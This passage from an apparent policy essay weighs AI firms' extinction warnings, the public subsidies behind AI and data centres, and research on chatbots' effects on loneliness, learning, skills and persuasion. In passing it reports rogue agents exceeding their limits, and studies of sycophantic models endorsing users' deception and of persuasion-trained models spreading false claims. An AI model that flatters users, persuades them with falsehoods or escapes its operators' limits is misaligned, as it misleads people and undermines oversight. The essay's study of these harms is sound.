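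Companies that don't believe their own warnings shouldn't be willing to make sacrifices because of them, so sacrifices are a better test of sincerity. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz goes through lists from Amodei and one of his critics. The evidence for sincerity includes the months in which Anthropic held back its Mythos model, its clash with the US military and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. The evidence against includes $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on automating AI research and the abandoned promise to pause. Together they fit a company whose leaders believe the warnings and also badly want to win. This explains more of what Anthropic has done than assuming either that the warnings are a ploy or that its leaders act only out of concern for safety.

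The claim that the warnings are marketing is least plausible when the people giving them gain nothing from them. Hinton gave up his job at Google. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that Coxon has pledged to donate his equity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose founder was giving such warnings long before ChatGPT, wants the companies to stop. Tegmark warned people thinking of buying Anthropic's shares that they would be risking the lives of their loved ones. In his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, the economics writer Noah Smith, who doesn't work for an AI company, says he sees a substantial chance that viruses designed with AI will kill most people on Earth within a decade or two.

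Having no shares doesn't make someone fully independent. The Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic's leaders provide nearly all the money for AI safety research, and that researchers hesitate to criticise the company for fear of losing funding. That would bias them towards trusting Anthropic and towards thinking their subject matters. This bias doesn't explain Hermer's or Smith's views. Sincere people can also be wrong, and can help the industry without meaning to. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over similar fears and leads the AI Futures Project, thinks the chief executives' talk of slowing down is using up public anger that could have produced real limits.

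Prospect makes a more careful objection, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It argues that enthusiasts and prophets of doom both proclaim AI's awesome power, and that journalists treat the people who build it as the only experts. The linguist Emily Bender complains in the magazine that critics end up in the "sceptics box". The objection also applies to Mittelstadt and Wachter, who may help spread the idea that AI is almost unimaginably powerful when they quote the companies' warnings to demand more from them. They could reply that their argument depends only on companies making these claims while asking for public support.

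### What an extinction estimate can show

Published estimates differ widely, partly because people are estimating different things. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, but that could include disasters that don't kill everyone. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%.

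| Who | Event | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | More than 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power | None in most versions | 5% or 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |

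Other surveys cover smaller disasters. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* reports that 272 experts surveyed by MIT gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030. In that survey, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Amodei's scenario of a hijacked internet might well meet that definition.

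The gap between Hubinger's estimate and the superforecasters' matters for policy. By the earlier arithmetic, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by about 0.4 percentage points. That is slightly more than the superforecasters' estimate of the total risk, so on those assumptions they should reject the delay, while Hubinger should readily accept it.

The superforecasters' low estimate is less reassuring than it looks. In the same tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. The AI experts' estimate of 8.6% was also too low, but closer. People who underestimate how fast AI improves may also underestimate its dangers, though predicting a test score is very different from predicting whether an AI will try to kill everyone and succeed.

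Waiting won't settle who is right about the risk of extinction, because the estimates can't be checked against repeated outcomes as weather forecasts can. Suppose a reader gives even odds to a 10% risk and a 0.1% risk over the next decade. If humanity survives the decade, the reader should lower the odds of the 10% figure only from 50% to about 47%, since survival was likely under both estimates.

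The people who make the estimates are also self-selected. Someone who thinks the danger is absurd is unlikely to spend a career on alignment, and someone who thinks it is nearly certain may refuse to work at an AI company. So Hubinger's figure is poor evidence that the risk is 10% rather than 3% or 30%, but much better evidence that people with access to unreleased models, and a good deal to lose by saying so, don't consider the risk negligible. That is enough to justify some precautions, though a government can't use it to decide how many years to wait.

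### Whether present harms and extinction compete for attention

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from dangers that already exist, such as military AI that helps kill people. In 2024, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute and two colleagues, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, similarly argued that worry about AI helping someone build biological or nuclear weapons had crowded out discussion of the surveillance and targeting systems that armies were already using. In Prospect, Jack Stilgoe of University College London warns that people who regulate for "a future fantasy" lose sight of who has power now.

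News coverage gives them some support. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in 'risk of extinction'* (2023) mentions an analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism research group, which found that the media paid disproportionate attention to existential risk. But if newspapers had covered extinction less, they might have given the space to subjects unrelated to AI, such as football.

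Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect on readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them more. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim. But participants read only a few headlines, and the experiments didn't test whether months of such headlines change how a parliament divides its time.

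The events of September suggest that people with these two kinds of worry can even help each other. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how people who were angry about data centres joined forces with people who feared rogue agents. Many on the left had distrusted the second group as part of Silicon Valley. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, tells readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation.

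Some remedies would serve both groups. Outside evaluators with real access could look for discrimination as well as deception, and companies that had to pay for the damage their agents did would have a reason to prevent both small and large disasters. Other remedies would serve only one group. Lawmakers with time for only one bill would still have to choose between, for example, a cap on computing power meant to stop a swarm of agents and a rule against biased recruitment software.

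## How much the public pays for AI

How much a wellbeing condition on public support could achieve depends partly on how much support there is to withhold. Governments publish figures for their direct spending on AI and for some tax breaks, but hardly anyone can say how much cheap land or a weaker data protection law is worth.

### Europe's gigafactories

In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, at a total cost of about €30 billion. It expects private investors to supply €20 billion, as Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. The public would pay the other €10 billion.

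Verdict's *EU to fund seven AI gigafactories with $11.5bn plan* breaks the EU's contribution down by site. Up to four smaller projects could each get €100 million in a first phase and €400 million in a second. Up to three larger ones could each get €200 million and then €800 million. In millions of euros, the first phase comes to

(4 × 100) + (3 × 200) = 1,000

and the second to

(4 × 400) + (3 × 800) = 4,000.

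The Commission expects member states to match both amounts, which makes €10 billion.

When bidding opened, only the first €1 billion was a firm EU commitment, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). That is a little over €2 for each person in the EU. The rest depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which member states had yet to agree on. Some national money is also uncertain. Bidding for the larger sites closed on 3 December, but the organisers moved the deadline for the smaller ones to February 2027 to give governments time to commit funds, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

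Even if governments spend the full €10 billion, they will be buying computing time, so only the amount they pay above a fair price is a subsidy. If they pay €10 billion for computing time worth €8 billion, for example, the subsidy is €2 billion. Investors still benefit from having a guaranteed customer, and EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the public money as a way of reducing their risk. Nobody can put a figure on that benefit until the winners sign contracts.

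### Britain's £700 million

Britain's AI package of October 2026 is smaller, and most of it isn't for AI companies. The priced items in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) add up to £621 million. By Budget day the government had added a £60 million fund to help organisations adopt AI and another £20 million for buying research from British companies. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, lists both additions in its analysis, *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026).

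| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Security, including biosecurity and cyber defence | £415 million | 59% |
| Investing in British AI companies and buying from them | £140 million | 20% |
| Helping other organisations and places use AI | £105 million | 15% |
| Chip design skills and research on AI's economic effects | £41 million | 6% |

Only the second row is clearly support for AI companies. It includes £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund to invest in companies, and if the fund takes shares, the public will be an actual shareholder.

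The security money is better evidence for another step in the Oxford argument, that the public bears the risks. The £415 million includes £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests new models. The same Budget sets aside £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Taxpayers would not need this unit if companies' agents stayed within their limits.

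OpenAI and Anthropic, for their part, will give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits probably cost the companies much less than that, since running a model for one more customer is cheap compared with building it.

UKRI, the public body that funds British research, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, which is more than the Budget package. Much of that will presumably go to universities, and companies will benefit from it mainly by hiring the people it trains and reading what they publish.

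### American tax breaks

American states support data centres mainly through tax breaks. Most of them exempt servers, cooling systems and other equipment from sales tax, and the cost has grown much faster than legislators expected. Bloomberg Government's *Data centers won billions in tax breaks* reports that Texas first expected to lose $130 million in fiscal year 2025 but lost more than $1 billion.

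| State | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | $330 million (first estimate for fiscal 2026) | $2.5 billion (revised estimate for fiscal 2026) |
| Virginia | $1.3 billion (fiscal 2024) | $1.9 billion (fiscal 2025) |
| Ohio | $555 million (2024) | $1.6 billion (2025) |
| Texas | $1 billion (fiscal 2025) | $1.3 billion (fiscal 2026, projected) |

Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies and wants to end those for data centres, got most of these figures from the states. AutoInformed's *Data center tax abatements threaten state budgets and you* reprints its findings. The latest figures add up to $7.3 billion, though they cover different years and two are projections. Texas could pay for its entire new school voucher programme with the tax it is giving up, according to Truthout's *Texas’s Tax Breaks for Data Centers May Be Largest for Any State*. But data centres also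 store email and stream films, and the figures don't separate that work from AI.

The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, denies that these exemptions are subsidies. Its *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) argues that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, and servers are business equipment. The usual reason for such exemptions is that customers would otherwise pay tax twice, once on the product and again, through its price, on the machines that made it.

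This is a good argument where a state treats every business the same way. It works less well in Virginia, where a data centre operator gets the exemption only after signing an agreement that sets minimum investment and new jobs. A state just applying ordinary tax principles wouldn't ask for anything in return.

Several states are reconsidering their tax exemptions for data centres. Ohio's governor stopped accepting new applicants, and Collins (2026) reports in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* that repeal could raise the cost of new data centres by 7% or more. That increase would hurt, but it is a small part of a project's total cost.

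### Public support and private spending in Virginia

Virginia is the world's largest data centre market, and it publishes both the tax break and the private investment for the same year. In fiscal year 2025, operators invested $48.6 billion and saved $1.94 billion in sales tax, according to Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The tax break was therefore worth

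1.94 ÷ 48.6 = 4.0%

of what the companies spent. The companies reported these figures themselves and nobody checked them independently. They also leave out any incentives from local governments, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

Private investors paid about 25 times as much as the state gave up, which matters to any claim that the public funds AI. Still, a person who put up 4% of the money for a business would expect something back, although not control of it. Governments would supply a much larger share, a third, of the money for the planned European gigafactories. No comparable worldwide total exists for public support, but the $2.7 trillion that Gartner expects the world to spend on AI in 2026 is far larger than any of the public sums above.

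Defenders of the tax break say Virginia already gets something back. The Department of Taxation estimates that the investments and jobs of fiscal year 2025 will produce $3.07 billion in state and local taxes over five years, 1.6 times the tax forgone. However, that figure includes tax from data centres that companies would have built in Virginia anyway.

To allow for that, let *a* be the share of the investment that would have come without the exemption. Virginia would then have collected *a* times the normal tax revenue plus *a* times the sales tax it now forgoes. In billions of dollars, that is

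*a* × (3.07 + 1.94)

compared with 3.07 − 1.94 = 1.13 when it grants the exemption.

The department assumes that only 10% of the investment would have come anyway. On that assumption, Virginia would have collected $0.5 billion without the exemption, so granting it was a good deal. But in November 2026 the legislature's auditor, known as JLARC, lowered its estimate of the share of data centre activity due to the exemption from 90 to 100% to about half, as Heckt reports in *JLARC*. If half the investment would have come anyway, Virginia would have collected $2.5 billion without the exemption, and granting it cost the public about $1.4 billion. The exemption pays for itself only if at least about 77% of the investment depends on it.

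This also weakens earlier praise for the exemption. Cardinal News (2026) reported in June that JLARC's reviews had ranked the exemption second among the state's incentives, but those reviews used the old assumption. JLARC found in its new report that each dollar of the exemption brings the state 22 cents in revenue.

That figure leaves out local taxes, which are large in some places. Loudoun County collected $1.2 billion in property tax from data centres, 39% of its budget, and *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) gives an expected $1.3 billion for this year. The whole state helps pay for the data centre tax break, but Loudoun benefits much more from it than counties without data centres do.

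Jobs are a weaker justification. The operators added 1,610 jobs in fiscal year 2025, so the state and its localities gave up about $1.2 million for each new one. The figure falls to about $62,000 per job if we count all 31,502 jobs that the department credits to data centres, including existing jobs and jobs at other businesses. The lower figure makes sense only if nearly all of those jobs would disappear without the exemption.

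In June, Virginia decided to keep the exemption but tax data centres' electricity. National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) puts the tax at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, capped at $600 million a year across all data centres. The tax expires in 2028 and, even at the cap, would recover less than a third of what the exemption cost in fiscal year 2025.

### Electricity, water and land

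Cheap power may be the most valuable support Britain gives a data centre. The government says a 500-megawatt data centre in one of its AI Growth Zones could save up to £80 million a year on electricity, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *AI Growth Zones In The UK To Promote AI Data Centre Investment* (2025). At that rate, one such site would save more in nine years than the whole £700 million package costs.

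Other customers don't necessarily pay for the zones' lower electricity rates. TechRadar's *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities* explains that the zones offer these rates in regions with surplus power, such as places with many wind farms. If a wind farm would otherwise have to switch off, selling its power cheaply costs almost nobody anything. But where power is scarce, a discount for one customer usually raises the price for the rest.

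People disagree about whether data centres raise household bills partly because both outcomes are possible. Suppose a network costs £1 billion a year and carries 10 million megawatt-hours, so customers pay £100 for each. A 500-megawatt data centre that runs all year adds 4.38 million megawatt-hours. If serving it costs the network another £200 million a year, the average charge falls to

£1,200 million ÷ 14.38 million = £83.

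If serving the data centre costs £600 million, the charge rises to £111. The charge rises whenever that cost exceeds £438 million, which is what the data centre pays at the old price. If the government gives the data centre an £80 million discount at other customers' expense, the threshold drops to £358 million. techUK argues that data centres spread fixed costs over more customers, which is true when the cost is below the threshold, but above it households help pay for the data centre's cables.

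Households bear the largest share of the cost when a network builds for a data centre that never opens. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, proposed in July that large projects put down a returnable deposit of between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt. A 500-megawatt project would have to deposit up to £356 million, and would lose it if the project collapsed, according to Mondaq's *Connecting New GB Data Centres*. Through its new Data Centre Covenant, the government also asks operators to pay a fair share of the energy costs they create, so that households "do not pick up the bill", as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The UK Government’s Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026) puts it. Officials evidently take the risk to households seriously, though neither measure proves that households are paying now.

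Wachter's main example is Ireland, where data centres use about a fifth of the electricity. She writes in Computer Weekly that demand for power and water there already exceeds supply, and that residents face higher utility prices and are losing access to public land. Ireland is a sensible example because a small grid with many data centres should show the effect early. But Irish electricity bills also depend heavily on the price of gas, so a rise in bills alone doesn't show that data centres caused it. Most Irish households pay for water through general taxation, so a shortage would hardly affect their bills. They would notice it through low pressure, restrictions or delays in building new homes.

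How much the public loses when a data centre takes up land depends on what was there before. Losing a meadow that people walk in is a real loss. But in North Wales, a developer wants to build a 450-megawatt data centre on a factory site derelict since 2008, and more than 26,000 people have signed a petition against it. TechRadar reports that locals see no clear and lasting benefit to them. Their complaint is close to Wachter's, and it would remain even if the land were worthless.

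### Books and other writing

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors puts a price on one kind of human writing, at about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Strictly speaking, the company is paying for having downloaded pirated copies. The judge had ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books was fair use under American copyright law, so on that reasoning a company that buys one copy of each book owes its author nothing more. The settlement is less than 2% of the $81 billion Anthropic raised by selling shares.

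Most people whose writing companies use to train AI have not been paid for it. Forum posts, recipes and product reviews are hard to price because removing any one of them would barely affect a model, but removing all of them would make it useless. The "return" owed for people's writing could therefore be trivial if each author sold posts separately, or enormous if all the authors bargained together. American companies currently don't have to work out the amount because of the law on fair use.

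### What weaker rules are worth

The Digital Omnibus has one bill on AI and another on data. Negotiators have agreed on the AI bill, which delays the AI Act's rules for many high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027. These systems include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. People wrongly rejected by such software during the delay will lack protections that the original timetable promised. Those protections were in the law but not yet in force, so the delay falls between repealing a right people already use and failing to create a new one.

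The data bill, which would loosen the rules on AI training and automated decisions, was still a proposal in the summer of 2026. So was the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would speed up building permits. This would mostly affect people who live near planned data centres, who would presumably have less time to object. Parliament and national governments can change both bills before they become law.

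Weaker rules transfer no money from taxpayers to companies, and the €433 million that the AI bill might save is a poor measure of any subsidy. If a rule costs a company €1 million a year and prevents €200,000 of harm, repealing it saves the company €1 million while the public loses €200,000, so the other €800,000 comes at nobody's expense. If the rule had prevented €3 million of harm, the public would lose three times as much as the company saved.

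Someone would have to estimate the harm to tell which example the Omnibus resembles. Wachter complains that policymakers never estimate, for instance, how many people will lose legal recourse when AI harms them, or how many more will face discrimination. Her complaint is fair, but without such estimates she can't show that the regulatory subsidy is large, and its size is the least certain of all the kinds of public support.

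### Figures that companies keep secret

Better bookkeeping could fill some of these gaps, but others exist because the law keeps the figures secret. Virginia bars its tax officials from publishing any figure that could identify a company. JLARC found that five companies received 82% of the exemption's value in 2023, a finding The Commonwealth Institute cites, but the public can't look up how much each one received. Indiana has been more open, disclosing that Amazon received more than 83% of the benefit from the state's exemption in 2025.

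Fourteen states that exempt data centres from taxes don't publish the full revenue they lose each year. Illinois stopped publishing an annual figure in fiscal year 2023, Fortune (2026) reports, although the number of exempt projects rose from six in 2020 to 27 by 2024. In Wisconsin, the cost became public because a state senator asked for it. If companies build four planned projects there, the state will lose $1.5 billion during construction and $269 million a year afterwards. The national total is therefore unknown, and the states that publish figures may not be typical of those that don't.

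Water and electricity use is even harder to find out in Europe. Operators have to report each data centre's consumption to a database that the public pays for, but the public isn't allowed to see the figures because a 2024 EU regulation makes them commercially confidential. *Consent Not Required*, a strongly critical blog post by Powell, cites a finding by Investigate Europe that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope proposed the confidentiality clause and the Commission adopted it almost word for word. Ten legal scholars told Investigate Europe that the clause probably breaks EU law on fundamental rights and an international treaty on access to environmental information.

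## Whether AI improves or harms people's wellbeing

Wachter and colleagues think AI puts all three of the sources of happiness they identify at risk. They say that chatbots that mimic empathy leave less room for human company (relatedness), students and workers who rely on AI lose skills (competence), and flattering chatbots and new kinds of advertising interfere with people's choices (autonomy). Researchers have now run enough experiments to check parts of each causal claim.

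### Companion chatbots and loneliness

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. In the median country, 33% had used AI as a companion or friend. According to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*, those who had were at about 70% higher odds of being very lonely than those who hadn't, after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The difference sounds smaller in percentages. If 26% of young people without an AI companion are very lonely, 70% higher odds means about 37% of those with one are.

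The survey could have produced these numbers even if AI companions had no effect on loneliness. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are very lonely for reasons unrelated to AI, and 41% of them try an AI companion, compared with 29% of the others.

| | Has used an AI companion | Has not |
|---|---|---|
| Very lonely | 123 | 177 |
| Not very lonely | 203 | 497 |

In this invented example 326 people, or 33%, have used a companion, and their odds of being very lonely are

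(123 ÷ 203) ÷ (177 ÷ 497) = 1.7

times those of the rest. Both figures match Gallup's, but the chatbots made nobody lonelier. Adjusting for age or country doesn't solve this, because the survey asked each person only once and can't show who was lonely before trying a companion. Gallup's researchers say the same in the passages that Gault (2026) quotes in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

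The 33% figure is uncertain. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) reports that Gallup conducted 15,925 interviews but chose people at random only in Kenya and South Africa. In the other 14 countries it used online samples, which may include too many heavy internet users.

The survey fits the theory that close human ties matter. The share of young people who were very lonely fell from 32% to 21% as the quality of their in-person friendships rose, but stayed at about a third regardless of the quality of their online-only friendships. However, this result has the same weakness as the one about AI.

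Following the same people over time lets researchers see whether the chatbot use or the loneliness came first. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a study in *Psychological Science* that tracked chatbot use and loneliness for a year among more than 2,000 people in English-speaking countries. The researchers also recorded major life events, since a divorce, for example, could make someone lonely and also lead them to download a companion app. The Star interprets the results as showing that chatbots clearly don't make people less lonely. The study is better evidence than a single survey, but people still chose whether to use a chatbot.

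Only a randomised trial removes that problem. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent at least ten minutes a day either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants and lasted 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or on participants' relationships. Its users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one week and after two, which would be surprising if the chatbot had satisfied their need for company.

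With about 90 people in each group, though, the researchers were likely to detect only a fairly large effect, of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. They could easily have missed a slight increase in loneliness caused by the companion.

Other trials found benefits. The Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas and colleagues had about 1,100 people rate their loneliness from 1 to 100 each day. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools could fight the loneliness endemic* reports that the ratings of those who used a companion app fell by an average of 16 points over a week. In a follow-up with 600 people, 15 minutes with a companion reduced loneliness by 20 points and 15 minutes with a real person by 19, while watching YouTube had no effect. The participants gave those ratings immediately after the conversation, so the result shows that a chatbot can make someone feel less lonely for a while, but not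 that it helps as much as a person in the long run.

A longer trial gave 486 American undergraduates either an AI wellbeing app called Flourish or their usual care for six weeks. The students with the app became more resilient, less lonely and felt a stronger sense of belonging, but their depression, anxiety and stress didn't improve significantly. Flourish's designers built it to improve wellbeing, and it suggested activities as well as conversation, so the result is weak evidence about a companion whose maker earns more the longer people talk to it.

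*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week study of 981 people in which the heaviest users were lonelier and socialised less. The researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and conversation, but not how much people used it. The finding about heavy use is therefore a correlation, like Gallup's, although people often cite it as experimental proof of harm.

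Together, the trials give little reason to think that a few weeks with a companion makes the average adult lonelier. They hardly test Wachter and colleagues' greatest fear, that people will gradually spend less time with each other. Ten minutes a day takes almost no time away from friends, and few of the participants were children. The 74's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’* describes a survey of 2,383 Americans aged 13 to 24 in which some used AI as one source of support among many. Others also had plenty of friends but used AI instead of talking to them, because they felt they couldn't bring their problems to the people around them. The average effect across both groups could be zero even if the second group became more isolated.

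### Learning with AI and without it

Researchers have studied education much more thoroughly. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education and judged that 52 could show cause and effect. Only 10 of the 52 involved American school pupils or their teachers, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026).

Earlier summaries were much more positive. In *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, Sawchuk (2026) reports on an audit of 14 meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. All 14 concluded that AI helps people learn, but the audit found that none met basic standards. One combined a study of physical education in primary schools with a study of simulations for medical students. Anyone who cites a large average effect to defend AI in schools is probably relying on meta-analyses like these.

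The best evidence of harm comes from students who let AI do the work. In one trial that Walker and colleagues include, about 1,000 Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with an ordinary chatbot got better marks in practice but did 17% worse in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints based on teachers' guidance largely avoided the loss.

In another study, 85 Brazilian undergraduates prepared a presentation. Those with ChatGPT spent 45% less time on the subject (3.2 hours instead of 5.8) but scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Some of them may have thought the time saved was worth the lower score.

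Students seem to do the same thing outside experiments. After ChatGPT came out, older students on an American mathematics platform began to spend less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. In supervised tests, their odds of answering the easily pasted problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, but comparing the two kinds of problem rules out many other explanations, such as a general decline in effort.

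AI can also teach. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on a trial in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classrooms used Google's Gemini in about half their lessons. Pupils worked in pairs on tasks their teacher had prepared, and the teacher then led a discussion. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other classrooms, enough to move a pupil in the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

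Google was testing its own product, but hired an outside organisation to write and run the tests. Of the 1,763 pupils who enrolled, 1,423 were in the final balanced sample, according to the AEA RCT Registry, and the losses were unrelated to pupils' groups. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more, so the lessons probably widened the gap between strong and weak pupils.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with about 7,200 students of AI tools that lecturers designed themselves, such as coaches that ask questions or simulated clients for students to interview. Students in classes with the tools gained 0.32 standard deviations in exams taken without AI. Li and colleagues think this worked because the lecturers knew their own students. That is plausible, but the trial can't show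 that the design made the difference, because it compared the lecturers' tools with ordinary teaching and not with a standard chatbot.

Not every AI tutor helps. In a trial with almost 7,000 American pupils aged roughly 11 to 14, an AI tutor on a mathematics platform slowed their practice without improving what they learned overall.

| Trial | How students got the AI | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
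| Li and colleagues, 19 universities | Lecturers designed it for their own classes | +0.32 |
| Google and Fab AI, Sierra Leone | Teachers built lessons around it | +0.26 |
| Trial in 20 US schools | Optional hints on a practice platform | No overall gain |
| Trial in Turkish high schools | Ordinary chatbot during practice | 17% worse in an exam |

The effects in the first two rows are in standard deviations, but they come from different tests. The pattern in the table may mean that AI works when a teacher is in charge of it, but four trials that also differ in country, age and subject can't establish that. Walker and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 199 American college students learned more from a chatbot that immediately gave the answer and an explanation than from one that gave hints first, the reverse of what happened in Turkey. Susanna Loeb, one of the review's authors,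 compares asking whether AI is good for learning to asking whether paper is good for learning.

### Feeling capable and being capable

In the theory that Wachter and colleagues use, people become happier by feeling effective, which an exam doesn't measure. How effective pupils feel can differ from how well they do on a test. When 344 pupils in England studied texts with a chatbot, by taking notes, or both, they preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, but those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered least.

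In a trial with 193 Turkish teachers, researchers gave some of them a chatbot for a semester to help with planning, assessment, feedback and administration. The teachers used it mainly to produce teaching materials. Their pupils' average exam scores didn't change, but the pupils became less motivated and less confident, even though nobody had told them that their teachers were using AI. In Li and colleagues' trial, students learned more but were no more satisfied with their courses. The estimated effect on satisfaction was −0.11 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

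If a wellbeing condition only required a subsidised tutoring company to show that its pupils felt more capable, the company could pass while teaching them less, and a company whose pupils learned a lot by struggling might fail.

### Skills at work

The best-known evidence that experienced workers can lose skills comes from a study of Polish doctors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked at four centres that had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% a few months afterwards.

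If the doctors had become less observant, about 6 in every 100 patients went home with a growth that a doctor would previously have found. But the study compared 1,443 patients before and after AI was introduced and wasn't a randomised trial. The doctors may have had more patients to see in the later period, or patients with fewer growths. The study also leaves out what the AI found when it was switched on, so it doesn't show whether patients were worse off overall.

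New skills are easier to study, because researchers can randomise who gets help. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of software tools. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it, and the assistant hardly saved them any time. Those who asked it to explain things did better than those who just had it write the code, much as in the studies of students. The research came from Anthropic, which sells such assistants and had no commercial reason to want this result. But the study covered only one task, and someone who will always have the assistant may not need the skill.

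### Flattery and persuasion

Chatbots flatter people partly because developers train them on users' ratings, and users like to hear that they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

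The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those given a flattering chatbot became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also thought its answers were better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

This is the strongest experimental support for any of the claims about autonomy. It also raises concerns about relatedness, since the people who didn't apologise presumably had a friend or partner waiting to hear from them. However, the experiments measured what people intended to do after a short conversation, not what they later did. Developers can also make a model less flattering.

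It is less obvious that flattery takes away autonomy. A man who decides not to apologise because a chatbot took his side may feel that the decision was entirely his own. Wachter and colleagues define autonomy in terms of acting willingly, so by their definition he hasn't lost any. To count this as a loss, they would need to add that people's reasons should not come from someone else's wish to keep them online. That is a sensible addition, but a survey that asks people how free they feel would not detect the problem.

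AI also affects people by persuading them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, because the models persuaded people with many factual claims, some of them false. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, had less effect.

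But changing someone's mind doesn't always harm them. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Someone who gives up a false belief after hearing good evidence is, if anything, more in control of their life. The danger is that people can also use AI's ability to persuade to sell bad products, such as a bad pension.

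In a May 2026 poll, 67% of American users of AI companions had asked them about health and lifestyle, 41% about money and 11% about how to vote, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*. The poll doesn't show that the advice changed what anyone did. The experiments on politics and personal quarrels also don't test advertising inside chatbots, which is another worry for Wachter and colleagues.

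### Health, access to help and time

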